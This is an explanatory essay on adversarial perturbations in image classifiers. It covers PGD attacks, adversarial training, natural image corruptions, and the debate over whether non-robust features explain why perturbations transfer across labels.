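# Why adversarial perturbations carry across labels, and how they differ from real-world changes to objects

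## Classifiers, perturbations and three meanings of transfer across labels

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which researchers train on large collections of labelled photographs. They make few mistakes on new pictures from the same collection. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a best accuracy of 99.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes.

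Such scores leave out two kinds of failure. First, someone who has a copy of the network can compute a change to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network return a wrong label. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example. Second, a network may err without anyone computing a change, such as when a familiar object lies on its side or near the edge of the frame, or when fog, blur or poor light obscures it. These are natural changes, meaning physically plausible changes to the object or the scene that do not alter the true label.

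An adversarial perturbation computed for one image or one network often works on others, and it seems to carry information about the wrong label it pushes the network towards. This has puzzled researchers since they first found such perturbations. People describe several different findings in nearly the same words, so we need some vocabulary to tell them apart.

### From pixels to a label

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 rescales it to between 0 and 1. The numbers, listed in a fixed order, form a vector *x*, which is a point in 3,072-dimensional space.

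The classifier *f* turns this vector into one score per class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest logit. In the last layer of a typical network, the logit for class *c* is a weighted sum, $z_c = w_c^\top h$, where *h* is the vector of numbers that the earlier layers have computed from the image and $w_c$ holds the weights for that class (notation from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*). The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

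The loss measures how wrong a network's output is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient with respect to the input can be computed in the same way. It is a list of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that networks are therefore easy to attack for the same reason that they are trainable. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the input gradient to change the picture.

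Without a limit on the change, an attacker could change the label by pasting a truck over the frog. Researchers therefore limit the perturbation's norm, a mathematical measure of its size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the perturbation's straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation within the chosen limit is norm-bounded, and the limit, usually written ε, is the budget.

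The usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and the brightest value. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for resistance to these attacks, uses it, and so do new papers such as *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026). Bunzel lists RobustBench's other budgets, which include an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A perturbation that moves every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74 on CIFAR-10, more than three times the L2 budget.

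No norm matches human judgement of similarity, but Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that experimenters use one mostly for convenience. Asking people to label every altered picture would be slow and expensive, so the experimenter gives every point within a distance ε of the original the same label, and picks ε small enough for that label to remain true. Goodfellow prefers the L-infinity norm to L2 because it works better for this purpose. In the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, one 4 and one 9 are only 2.83 apart in L2, while a 4 with harmless random noise of at most 0.3 per pixel is 4.8 from its original. An L2 limit large enough to allow the noise would also allow the change of digit. Goodfellow calls this setup a toy game for basic research, with little bearing on how a real attacker would behave.

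### Why many small changes add up

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar gradient-based attacks earlier that year. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by L2 norm, that would make the network return that label. They found one for every image they tried. In one demonstration, the network labelled a set of quite different photographs, each altered almost invisibly, as "ostrich".

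"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also compares adversarial perturbations with random noise. For one small network trained on MNIST, perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. In another experiment, two networks of the same design were trained on separate halves of the MNIST training images. Perturbations computed on one network and scaled up to size 0.1 made the other misclassify 43% of test images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Without scaling, the perturbations caused errors on only 5.9% of test images, so they did carry over, but weakly.

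Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. Take a classifier with two classes and one score, $s = w^\top x + b$, where a positive score means "frog" and a negative one "truck". Let the image have 3,072 values and let every weight be either +0.1 or −0.1. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by

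$$w^\top \eta = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} w_i\,\eta_i .$$

An attacker who wants to lower the score moves each value by 8/255 against the sign of its weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 8/255, or about 0.0031. Because all 3,072 changes push the score in the same direction, together they lower it by about 9.6. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, the individual effects are just as large but mostly cancel. The average shift in the score is then zero, and its standard deviation is 0.1 × 8/255 × √3072, or about 0.17.

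If the original score is 5, the probability of "frog" is 99.3%. The aligned perturbation lowers the score to −4.6 and the probability to 1%, while a random perturbation one standard deviation in the wrong direction lowers the probability only to 99.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues give the aligned shift as ε*mn* for *n* inputs with average weight size *m*. If the weights are equal in size, a random shift of one standard deviation is ε*m*√*n*, so the aligned shift is √*n* times as large, whatever the budget. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

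Real networks are not weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly and are therefore easy to train. Their evidence is that an attack derived from the linear picture works. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε in the direction given by the sign of each entry of the input gradient:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

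where θ stands for the network's weights, *y* for the correct label and *L* for the loss. On a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s, a true weighted sum, a step of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On a multilayer network for all ten digits it produced an error rate of 89.4%. The success of so crude a step counts against the guess of Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples sit in rare, scattered pockets of image space, though it hardly proves that near-linearity is the whole cause.

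### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

A single step assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent drops that assumption and takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update rule is

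$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255 the procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image plus a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Run the network on the current image and compute the loss for the correct label.
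3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Raise each value by 2/255 where the gradient is positive and lower it by 2/255 where the gradient is negative.
5. Clip every value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.

For example, a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale may move between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, the first two steps raise it to 105 and then 107. The third step would raise it to 109, so the projection cuts it back to 108. The gradient may later change sign as the other pixels change, and the value then comes down again.

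This version is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, the target label. It computes the loss for that label instead of the correct one and changes the input to reduce it, which makes the target label more probable. Much of the evidence about labels depends on which kind of attack was used, because experimenters can test whether a perturbation makes another model predict the target label only if the attack had one.

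Projected gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that much worse perturbations are at least hard to reach with gradients. Still, a more thorough search usually finds more perturbations that fool the network. One of their MNIST networks kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one random start, but 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts. A reported accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against the worst perturbations. For this reason, RobustBench ranks models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

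The same search can serve as a defence. Adversarial training replaces the images in the training set with perturbed versions, computed afresh against the network as it changes. Mądry and colleagues express the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part is a search for the perturbation δ, within the allowed set *S*, that most increases the current network's loss. The outer part is a search for weights that keep the average loss over the data *D* low despite these perturbations. In practice, the training program alternates between the two, using a few steps of projected gradient descent to perturb each batch of images and then making one ordinary weight update on the perturbed images. The perturbed images keep their correct labels.

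On CIFAR-10, this gave Mądry and colleagues a network with 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack at 8/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey of RobustBench reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack. Bunzel also found that the CIFAR-10 models at this budget were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than normally trained networks of the same or a closely related design.

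### Which changes, and who chooses them

Adversarial perturbations and natural changes differ in two ways that people often conflate. The first is the set of allowed changes, which may be small edits to pixel values or physical changes to the object, the scene and the camera. The second is how a change is chosen from that set, which may be at random, by whatever happens to occur in the world, or by a search for the worst case. A computed pixel perturbation differs from a foggy photograph in both ways, so comparing error rates alone doesn't show which difference explains the gap.

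Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels. They kept these limits fixed and varied only how they chose the rotation and shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, catalogued changes that arise in ordinary use, from sensor noise to frost on the lens. Together with the attacks above, these studies provide examples for every cell.

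| Allowed changes | Drawn at random | As they occur in the world | Found by search for the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | Noise of size 0.1 on MNIST digits: 2.7% error (Szegedy and colleagues) | Speckle from a camera sensor in dim light | Projected gradient descent within 8/255 |
| Physical changes | Random rotation and shift: CIFAR-10 accuracy falls from 92.6% to 60.9% (Engstrom and colleagues) | Fog, or blur from a moving camera | The worst rotation and shift on a grid: accuracy falls to 2.8% (Engstrom and colleagues) |

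The rotations and shifts are digital operations on finished pictures, so they only approximate a tilted camera or an off-centre object. Even so, the search accounts for the entire drop from 60.9% to 2.8%, because the allowed changes were the same. Resistance to one set of changes also doesn't imply resistance to another. A network adversarially trained against pixel perturbations scored 6.0% against the worst rotation and shift.

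The search also works differently in the two rows. With three quantities to vary (one angle and two shifts), Engstrom and colleagues could try all 775 combinations on their grid. Gradient steps on those quantities left accuracy at 62.7%, no lower than a single random draw did. With 3,072 pixel values, there are too many combinations to try, but gradient steps work very well.

A person can also search for inputs that fool a model. Goodfellow's 2018 lecture includes a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag. Goodfellow looked for this setting because it might confuse a model, and the model tagged the picture only as "material". Goodfellow counts the photograph as an adversarial example, defining the term broadly as any input designed to cause a mistake. Most measurements use a narrower definition that covers only computed changes to an input.

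Two formulas make the distinction between random and worst-case choice exact. Let *C* be the set of allowed changes and let *c*(*x*) be the image *x* after change *c*. Average-case accuracy, in the form that Hendrycks and Dietterich propose, is

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big],$$

the share of correct answers when the changes come up with their assumed frequencies. Worst-case accuracy is

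$$A_{\text{worst}} = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y \ \text{ for every } c \in C\big),$$

the share of images that the classifier gets right under every allowed change. An image that fails under one rotation out of 775 hardly affects the average, if all are equally likely, but counts as a complete failure in the worst case. The average also depends on the frequencies that someone has assumed. A uniform draw between −30 and 30 degrees is easy to program, but it is unlikely to match the angles at which people hold cameras.

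A third quantity falls between these two. Hendrycks and Dietterich write their worst case as $\min_{\delta} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$, with the minimum outside the probability. Read literally, this means the attacker must choose a single δ for all images, which is harder than choosing a new one for each. Such perturbations exist, and one of the three findings about labels concerns them.

### Three meanings of transfer across labels

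In the broadest sense, a perturbation transfers when it works on a model or an image other than the one it was computed for. "Transfer across labels" can refer to at least three findings, and different experiments test them.

In one meaning of transfer, perturbations towards a label can teach that label to a new model. The experimenter perturbs pictures of birds until a network calls them bicycles, perturbs pictures of bicycles until it calls them birds, and stores each picture under its wrong label. The experimenter then trains a fresh network on these pictures alone and measures its accuracy on clean images. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* uses this example to explain an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, in which the fresh network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images. This is perturbation learning, which differs from adversarial training because the labels are deliberately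 wrong. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the result to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small allowed perturbation can reverse.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reported that a single faint pattern, added to almost any natural image, changes the label that a network returns. A more specific claim is that the pattern sends images of many classes to the same wrong label, called its dominant label, rather than scattering the errors over hundreds of labels. An experimenter can test this by adding the fixed pattern to images from every class and counting how often each wrong label appears. The test doesn't require a second network or training on perturbed images.

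In the remaining case, the experimenter computes a perturbation on one network, the source model, then shows the altered image to another, the receiving model, and compares their answers. If both are wrong, the receiving model may give the same wrong label or a different one. Goodfellow and colleagues made this comparison on MNIST in 2014, with a multilayer network as the source. A simpler softmax classifier gave the source's wrong label for 54.6% of the images that the source had misclassified. Among the images that both misclassified, the figure was 84.6%, compared with about 11% expected from a random choice among the nine wrong digits. A radial basis function network gave the source's wrong label in 54.3% of their shared errors. The rate of agreement therefore depends considerably on the denominator and the receiving model. The experiment of Szegedy and colleagues with disjoint training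 sets does not show whether networks agree on the wrong label, because it counted errors without recording the labels.

All three findings follow almost directly from the two-class weighted sum, which may be why people treat them as one. The aligned perturbation does not depend on the image, so the same pattern pushes every frog image towards "truck". If a second model has weights of the same size whose signs match the first model's on 60% of the pixels, this pattern lowers its score by about 1.9, eleven times the typical effect of random noise. A new model trained on the perturbed images learns a pattern that correlates with the label. But with two classes there is only one wrong label, so two models that both misclassify an image must give it the same label. An experiment needs more than two classes to test whether models agree on the wrong label.

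## Training on adversarial images with the wrong labels

If a perturbation towards "cat" worked only because of an accident in one network's weights, a new network could learn nothing about real cats from images with such perturbations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this through perturbation learning in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Their experiment is the main evidence that computed perturbations carry information about their target label. Other researchers soon raised objections, some of which narrow what the experiment supports.

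### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number. It might measure how furry the object looks, or how strongly some pattern too faint for people to notice is present. They state the definitions for two classes, with *y* = +1 for one (cats, say) and *y* = −1 for the other (dogs), and they scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data *D*. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

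$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho .$$

On average, then, the feature is higher for cats than for dogs. It is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if part of this correlation survives when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma .$$

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of allowed perturbations, and "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. After the attack, the feature's value is higher for dogs.

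A simple linear case shows how a feature can be both useful and non-robust. Let *f* measure a picture's position along one direction in pixel space, divided by σ, the standard deviation of the pictures along that direction. A perturbation of L2 length ε along this direction can lower *y·f*(*x*) by ε/σ, so an attack can reduce the feature's correlation with the label from ρ to ρ − ε/σ. With ρ = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, a feature with σ = 2 keeps a correlation of 0.05 and is robust. For a feature with σ = 0.1, the result is −4.7, so it is not robust, even though both features are equally useful on ordinary pictures. Robustness also depends on ε, and a feature that is robust at ε = 0.5 may not be at ε = 1.

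Ordinary training ignores this difference. The loss falls whenever the network uses a correlation with the label, whether or not an attacker could reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues therefore expect networks to learn both robust and non-robust features, and attacks to work by reversing the non-robust ones.

### A dog labelled "cat"

To test this, they built a training set in which only non-robust features should predict the label. The procedure for one CIFAR-10 picture of a dog is as follows.

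1. Train a source model, a ResNet-50, on the original pictures with their correct labels.
2. Take a dog from the training set and draw one of the ten labels at random. Suppose it is "cat".
3. Run 100 steps of targeted projected gradient descent on the dog picture, lowering the source model's loss for "cat" and keeping the perturbation within an L2 length of 0.5. Spread evenly, this would move each pixel value by about 2.3 of its 255 steps.
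4. Store the result, which still looks like a dog, under the label "cat".
5. Do the same for the rest of the training set, with a new random draw for each picture.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the stored pictures and labels only.
7. Test it on clean test pictures with their correct labels.

The random draw includes the true label, so about one picture in ten keeps it. A picture of a dog is equally likely to be labeled "dog", "cat" or "truck", so its visible contents should not help the new network predict the stored label. The perturbation does help, because when the label is "cat", the attack adds whatever pattern makes the source model predict "cat". If that pattern also occurs in real cats, a network that learns it from altered dogs, ships and frogs can use it to recognize cats in clean pictures.

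The new network classified 63.3% of the clean test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an L2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet that they grouped into nine kinds of animal.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random label and stored under it | 63.3% | 87.9% |
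| Perturbed towards the next label in a fixed order and stored under it | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row comes from a second dataset, which is the stricter test. The target label is always the class after the true one in CIFAR-10's list: aeroplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Our dog and every other dog would be labelled "frog", and every deer would be labelled "dog".

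In this permuted-label set, a picture's visible contents perfectly predict its stored label, but that label is wrong. Every training picture of a dog was labeled "frog", and the faint patterns that the source model associates with dogs appeared on pictures of deer labeled "dog". A network that had learned from shapes would therefore label a clean test picture of a dog "frog", and one that had learned from the faint patterns would label it "dog". The new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of clean pictures and the shifted label for 16.2%, so it relied more on the faint patterns, even though the shapes also fitted the training labels.

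Ilyas and colleagues supported this reading with a control, in which they rebuilt the permuted-label set using an adversarially trained source model. Small perturbations rarely change this model's output, so the perturbations made with it should contain few features of the target class. A network trained on these images gave the correct label for only 5.8% of the test set and the shifted label for 65.5%, as expected if it had learned from the shapes.

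They also checked that the networks had not benefited from repeated use of the same test pictures. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, the network trained on random labels scored 55% and the one trained on permuted labels scored 44%.

### The "robustified" dataset

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, removing them from the training pictures should make ordinary training produce a more robust network. Nobody can list these features and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. Let *g*(*x*) be the numbers in its last layer before the class scores. For a dog picture *x*, they take an unrelated training picture as a starting point, say a ship, and change its pixels by gradient descent to solve

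$$\min_{x_r}\,\lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2 .$$

After 1,000 steps, they store the resulting picture with the label "dog". This time they don't limit how much the picture can change. It ends up with the features that the robust network uses for the dog. Any other features come from the starting picture of the ship. They chose that picture without regard to the label, so these other features should not predict the label. This assumes that gradient descent doesn't change them, which the construction cannot guarantee.

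For comparison, they made a second version using a standard network instead of the adversarially trained one. Those pictures still look mostly like the images they started from. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, with L2 limits on the size of the attacks.

| Training | Clean | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the originals | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
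| Ordinary, on the robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on the version made with a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the originals | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary training on the robustified pictures gave a network some resistance to attack, so the choice of training data affects vulnerability. But this resistance is much weaker than what adversarial training gives, and later tests have been harsher. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the set in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* and used AutoAttack on networks trained on it. Accuracy under L2 perturbations ranged from 8.2% to 20.8%, depending on whether they also flipped, cropped and recoloured the pictures during training. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, accuracy was about 12%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reported 2.0% accuracy at 8/255 in *Adversarial Samples Are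 Not Created Equal*, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

Part of the shortfall may come from the difference between robustified and ordinary pictures. In the original study, a network trained on one version of the robustified set kept 62.5% accuracy under attack on unseen robustified pictures but only 48.3% on ordinary ones. Crawford and colleagues also find that robustified pictures still contain non-robust features, so the filtering seems to be incomplete. Li and colleagues conclude that the data are not the only source of vulnerability, which is consistent with the fact that robustifying the data recovers only part of the robustness.

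### Faint traces of visible features

The online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the work in August 2019. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), the same six people who wrote the original paper, answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

One comment on the random-label set was that an attack can slightly strengthen robust features as well as non-robust ones. The change is too small to affect what a person sees, but it may be large enough for a new network to learn from. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature equal to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which the attack can change by at most 0.1. Because the labels are random, the feature at first averages zero among the pictures labelled "cat" and among those labelled "dog", so it is useless for predicting the label. The attack then raises it by up to 0.1 when the target is "cat" and lowers it by up to 0.1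 when the target is "dog". The averages can reach +0.1 and −0.1, which lets a network learn the correct rule from a robust feature.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a linear classifier could learn from the random-label set using only robust features. Goh first trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and kept its ten features, which are weighted sums of pixels, so their robustness can be calculated exactly. A new linear classifier trained on the random-label set with only those features scored 23.5% on the ordinary test set. Robust features alone therefore carry a good part of what a classifier can learn from this dataset, and a deeper robust network might extract more.

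Goh describes the result as 23.5% "out of 88%", which appears to be a slip. The random-label figure of 87.9% is for Restricted ImageNet, while the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Using the correct figure makes the leakage look larger. The robust features score 13.5 points above the 10% expected from guessing, out of a possible 53.3. That is about a quarter, compared with about a sixth if the reference were 88%. The comparison is rough because the accuracies of two different classifiers don't divide neatly into shares. A control in the original paper also suggests leakage, since the new network still scored 25.2% when the source model for the random-label set was an adversarially trained network.

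On the permuted-label set, Goh's linear classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, as expected from the set's design. In the two-class example, the pictures labelled "cat" are now all dogs, and the attack can raise their robust feature only from −1 to −0.9, so that feature still strongly indicates the wrong answer. Engstrom and colleagues accept the objection and say it was one of their reasons for building the permuted-label set. Goh agrees that this set provides stronger evidence and finds it plausible that non-robust features account for most of its 43.7%. The claim that non-robust features suffice on their own should therefore rest on the 43.7%, even though the 63.3% is more striking.

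### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations are needed at all. Wallace trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and then ran it on all 50,000 training pictures. The network misclassified 18,768 of them. Wallace kept only those pictures, unaltered, and labeled each with the network's wrong prediction. A new network trained only on this set scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

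In a stranger variant, a network trained to classify handwritten digits labeled photographs of clothing with digits from 0 to 9, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained on these photographs and labels then classified handwritten digits with 91.0% accuracy. Wallace calls both results a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it behaves like the other. Even though the labels are wrong for the pictures, they carry information about the network that produced them. On this view, the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of distillation.

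In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field "frog". A new network that learns the same association from the mislabeled horse will label some real frogs correctly. They call this feature distillation and argue that it is what they had claimed, because copying a network's features helps on new pictures only if those features are useful. They also note that the effect occurs when the new network has a different design from the source model, so copied weights cannot explain it.

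Wallace's labels come from a network's responses to the pictures, so the labels themselves are informative. In the random-label set, the labels are random, so a network could learn nothing without the perturbations. Wallace is right that a network can learn from wrong labels without perturbations, but this doesn't explain how perturbations come to carry class information. His pictures also keep all their visible features, such as the green field, so his result doesn't show whether the useful features are robust.

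In a two-dimensional example, Wallace gave 32 random points random labels, trained a small network to fit them all, and then trained a second network on adversarial versions of the points with the wrong labels. The second network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Because the labels were random, there was no real pattern to learn, so the second network must have recovered part of the first one's arbitrary boundary. But the first network had trained on those same points. The CIFAR-10 test images are new to both networks, so an arbitrary boundary would be little help in classifying them.

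In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built a set of images labeled with the source model's own answers, but training on it did not work. This suggests that distillation is not the whole explanation, because if it were, any set labeled this way might be expected to work.

### Attacks that teach nothing about the true classes

Nakkiran set out to find perturbations that fool one network and no other. Besides the source model *f*, he trained ten more networks $f_i$ of the same design from different random starting weights. For a picture *x* with true label *y* and target label *t*, his attack looks within the budget for the perturbed picture that minimises

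$$L(f,x,t)+\mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big].$$

The first term pushes the source model towards the target label, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct label. Suppose the attack is meant to make the source model label a dog as "frog". Any pattern that really does go with frogs would tend to move all eleven networks towards "frog", so the second term penalises it, leaving patterns that are specific to the source model.

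At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the standard attack succeeded on the source model for 99.6% of pictures, and a newly trained network gave the target label for 52.1%. Nakkiran's attack succeeded on the source model for 98.6%, but a new network gave the target label for only 0.8%. Nakkiran then built a permuted-label set with each attack and trained a new network on each set.

| Attack used to build the set | Correct labels on clean test pictures | Shifted labels on clean test pictures |
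|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the new attack, the network learned almost nothing about the true classes and classified dogs as frogs, as the visible contents of its training images would suggest. The source model had assigned the stored labels in both cases, so labels that agree with the source model are not enough to transfer what it learned. Engstrom and colleagues cite this result as evidence against the distillation account.

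Ilyas et al. reply to Nakkiran that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They distinguish two possible explanations. In the first, perturbations exploit directions in pixel space that are irrelevant to classifying ordinary pictures, and better training might remove the problem. In the second, perturbations reverse features that help classify ordinary pictures. They aimed to show that the first explanation cannot account for all adversarial examples. Nakkiran holds that both kinds exist and that the attack method determines which kind is produced. The two sides now largely agree that standard attacks on standard networks produce perturbations that carry class information, and that equally successful perturbations can be constructed that carry almost none.

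Engstrom and colleagues' network gave the correct label more often than the shifted one, 43.7% against 16.2%, which they take as a sign that the perturbations contain more than a small leak of useful features. In Nakkiran's L-infinity run of the standard attack, the shifted label was more common, at 40.4% against 23.7% for the correct one. Nakkiran used 10 attack steps rather than 100, a different norm and a smaller network design. An accuracy of 23.7% is still well above guessing, and the network reached it although every shape in the training set was paired with the wrong label. But how strongly a new network relies on the faint patterns seems to depend on the details of the attack.

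Crawford and colleagues repeated both constructions to measure how common each kind of perturbation is. For every attacked picture, they measured how much the perturbation changed the average output of four other networks, which differed from the source model only in their random starting weights, and divided this by the typical difference between clean pictures of the two classes. A value of 1 means the perturbation changed the output as much as replacing the dog with a real frog would, while a value near 0 means the output hardly changed. They call examples near 0 adversarial bugs. A sizeable share of successful perturbations were bugs at small perturbation budgets, but at larger budgets most also changed the other networks' output.

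This metric measures transfer between near-identical networks, so it cannot independently show that transfer comes from shared features. Crawford and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which they took finished adversarial pictures and applied the same random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. Pictures from the standard attack kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Pictures from Nakkiran's kind of attack kept it 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the source model's prediction returned to the true label. The two kinds of perturbation therefore behave differently even on the network for which the attacker computed them. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between these extremes.

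Nakkiran also gives an example in which the data contain no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. The task is to tell all-black squares from all-white ones. Pixel values run from −1 for black to +1 for white, each pixel has random noise of up to 0.1, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple linear rule solves the task and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet on 10,000 such squares until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer for almost every test square.

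The network is probably vulnerable because each wrongly labelled white square has thousands of correctly labelled, nearly identical neighbours. To fit them all, the network's output must switch between "white" and "black" over tiny distances. Nakkiran found that the network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the example demonstrates that overfitting can cause vulnerability, and add that standard networks do not become vulnerable on this task without label noise or overfitting. The example shows that vulnerability can arise without useful faint patterns, but not how often that happens with photographs.

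Nakkiran also objects that the definition of non-robust features is vacuous, because every dataset has them under it. Suppose we add to a robust feature, such as furriness, a function that is close to zero on real pictures but changes sharply when someone alters a few pixels. The sum still predicts the label and an attacker can still reverse it, so it counts as useful and non-robust, even though all its predictive power comes from furriness. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions allow such mixtures, but answer that their experiments do not. In the permuted-label set, an attack would reverse only the useless part of the mixture and leave furriness attached to the wrong label, so a new network trained on that set could not do well on clean pictures. This seems right, and it means that the experiment supports a stronger claim than the formal definitions can express.

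### Other training methods and other pictures

All of these networks learned from labelled pictures, and "useful" meant useful for predicting those labels. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn without labels. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using the method that produced the robustified set, and trained networks on them in three ways. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to the features each network had learned and tested it on ordinary pictures.

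Li and colleagues report each accuracy as a fraction of what the same training method achieves on the original pictures, and score each kind of feature by its worst result across the methods. Robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust ones 0.307. Adversarial examples transferred well between three networks of different designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not "real" features.

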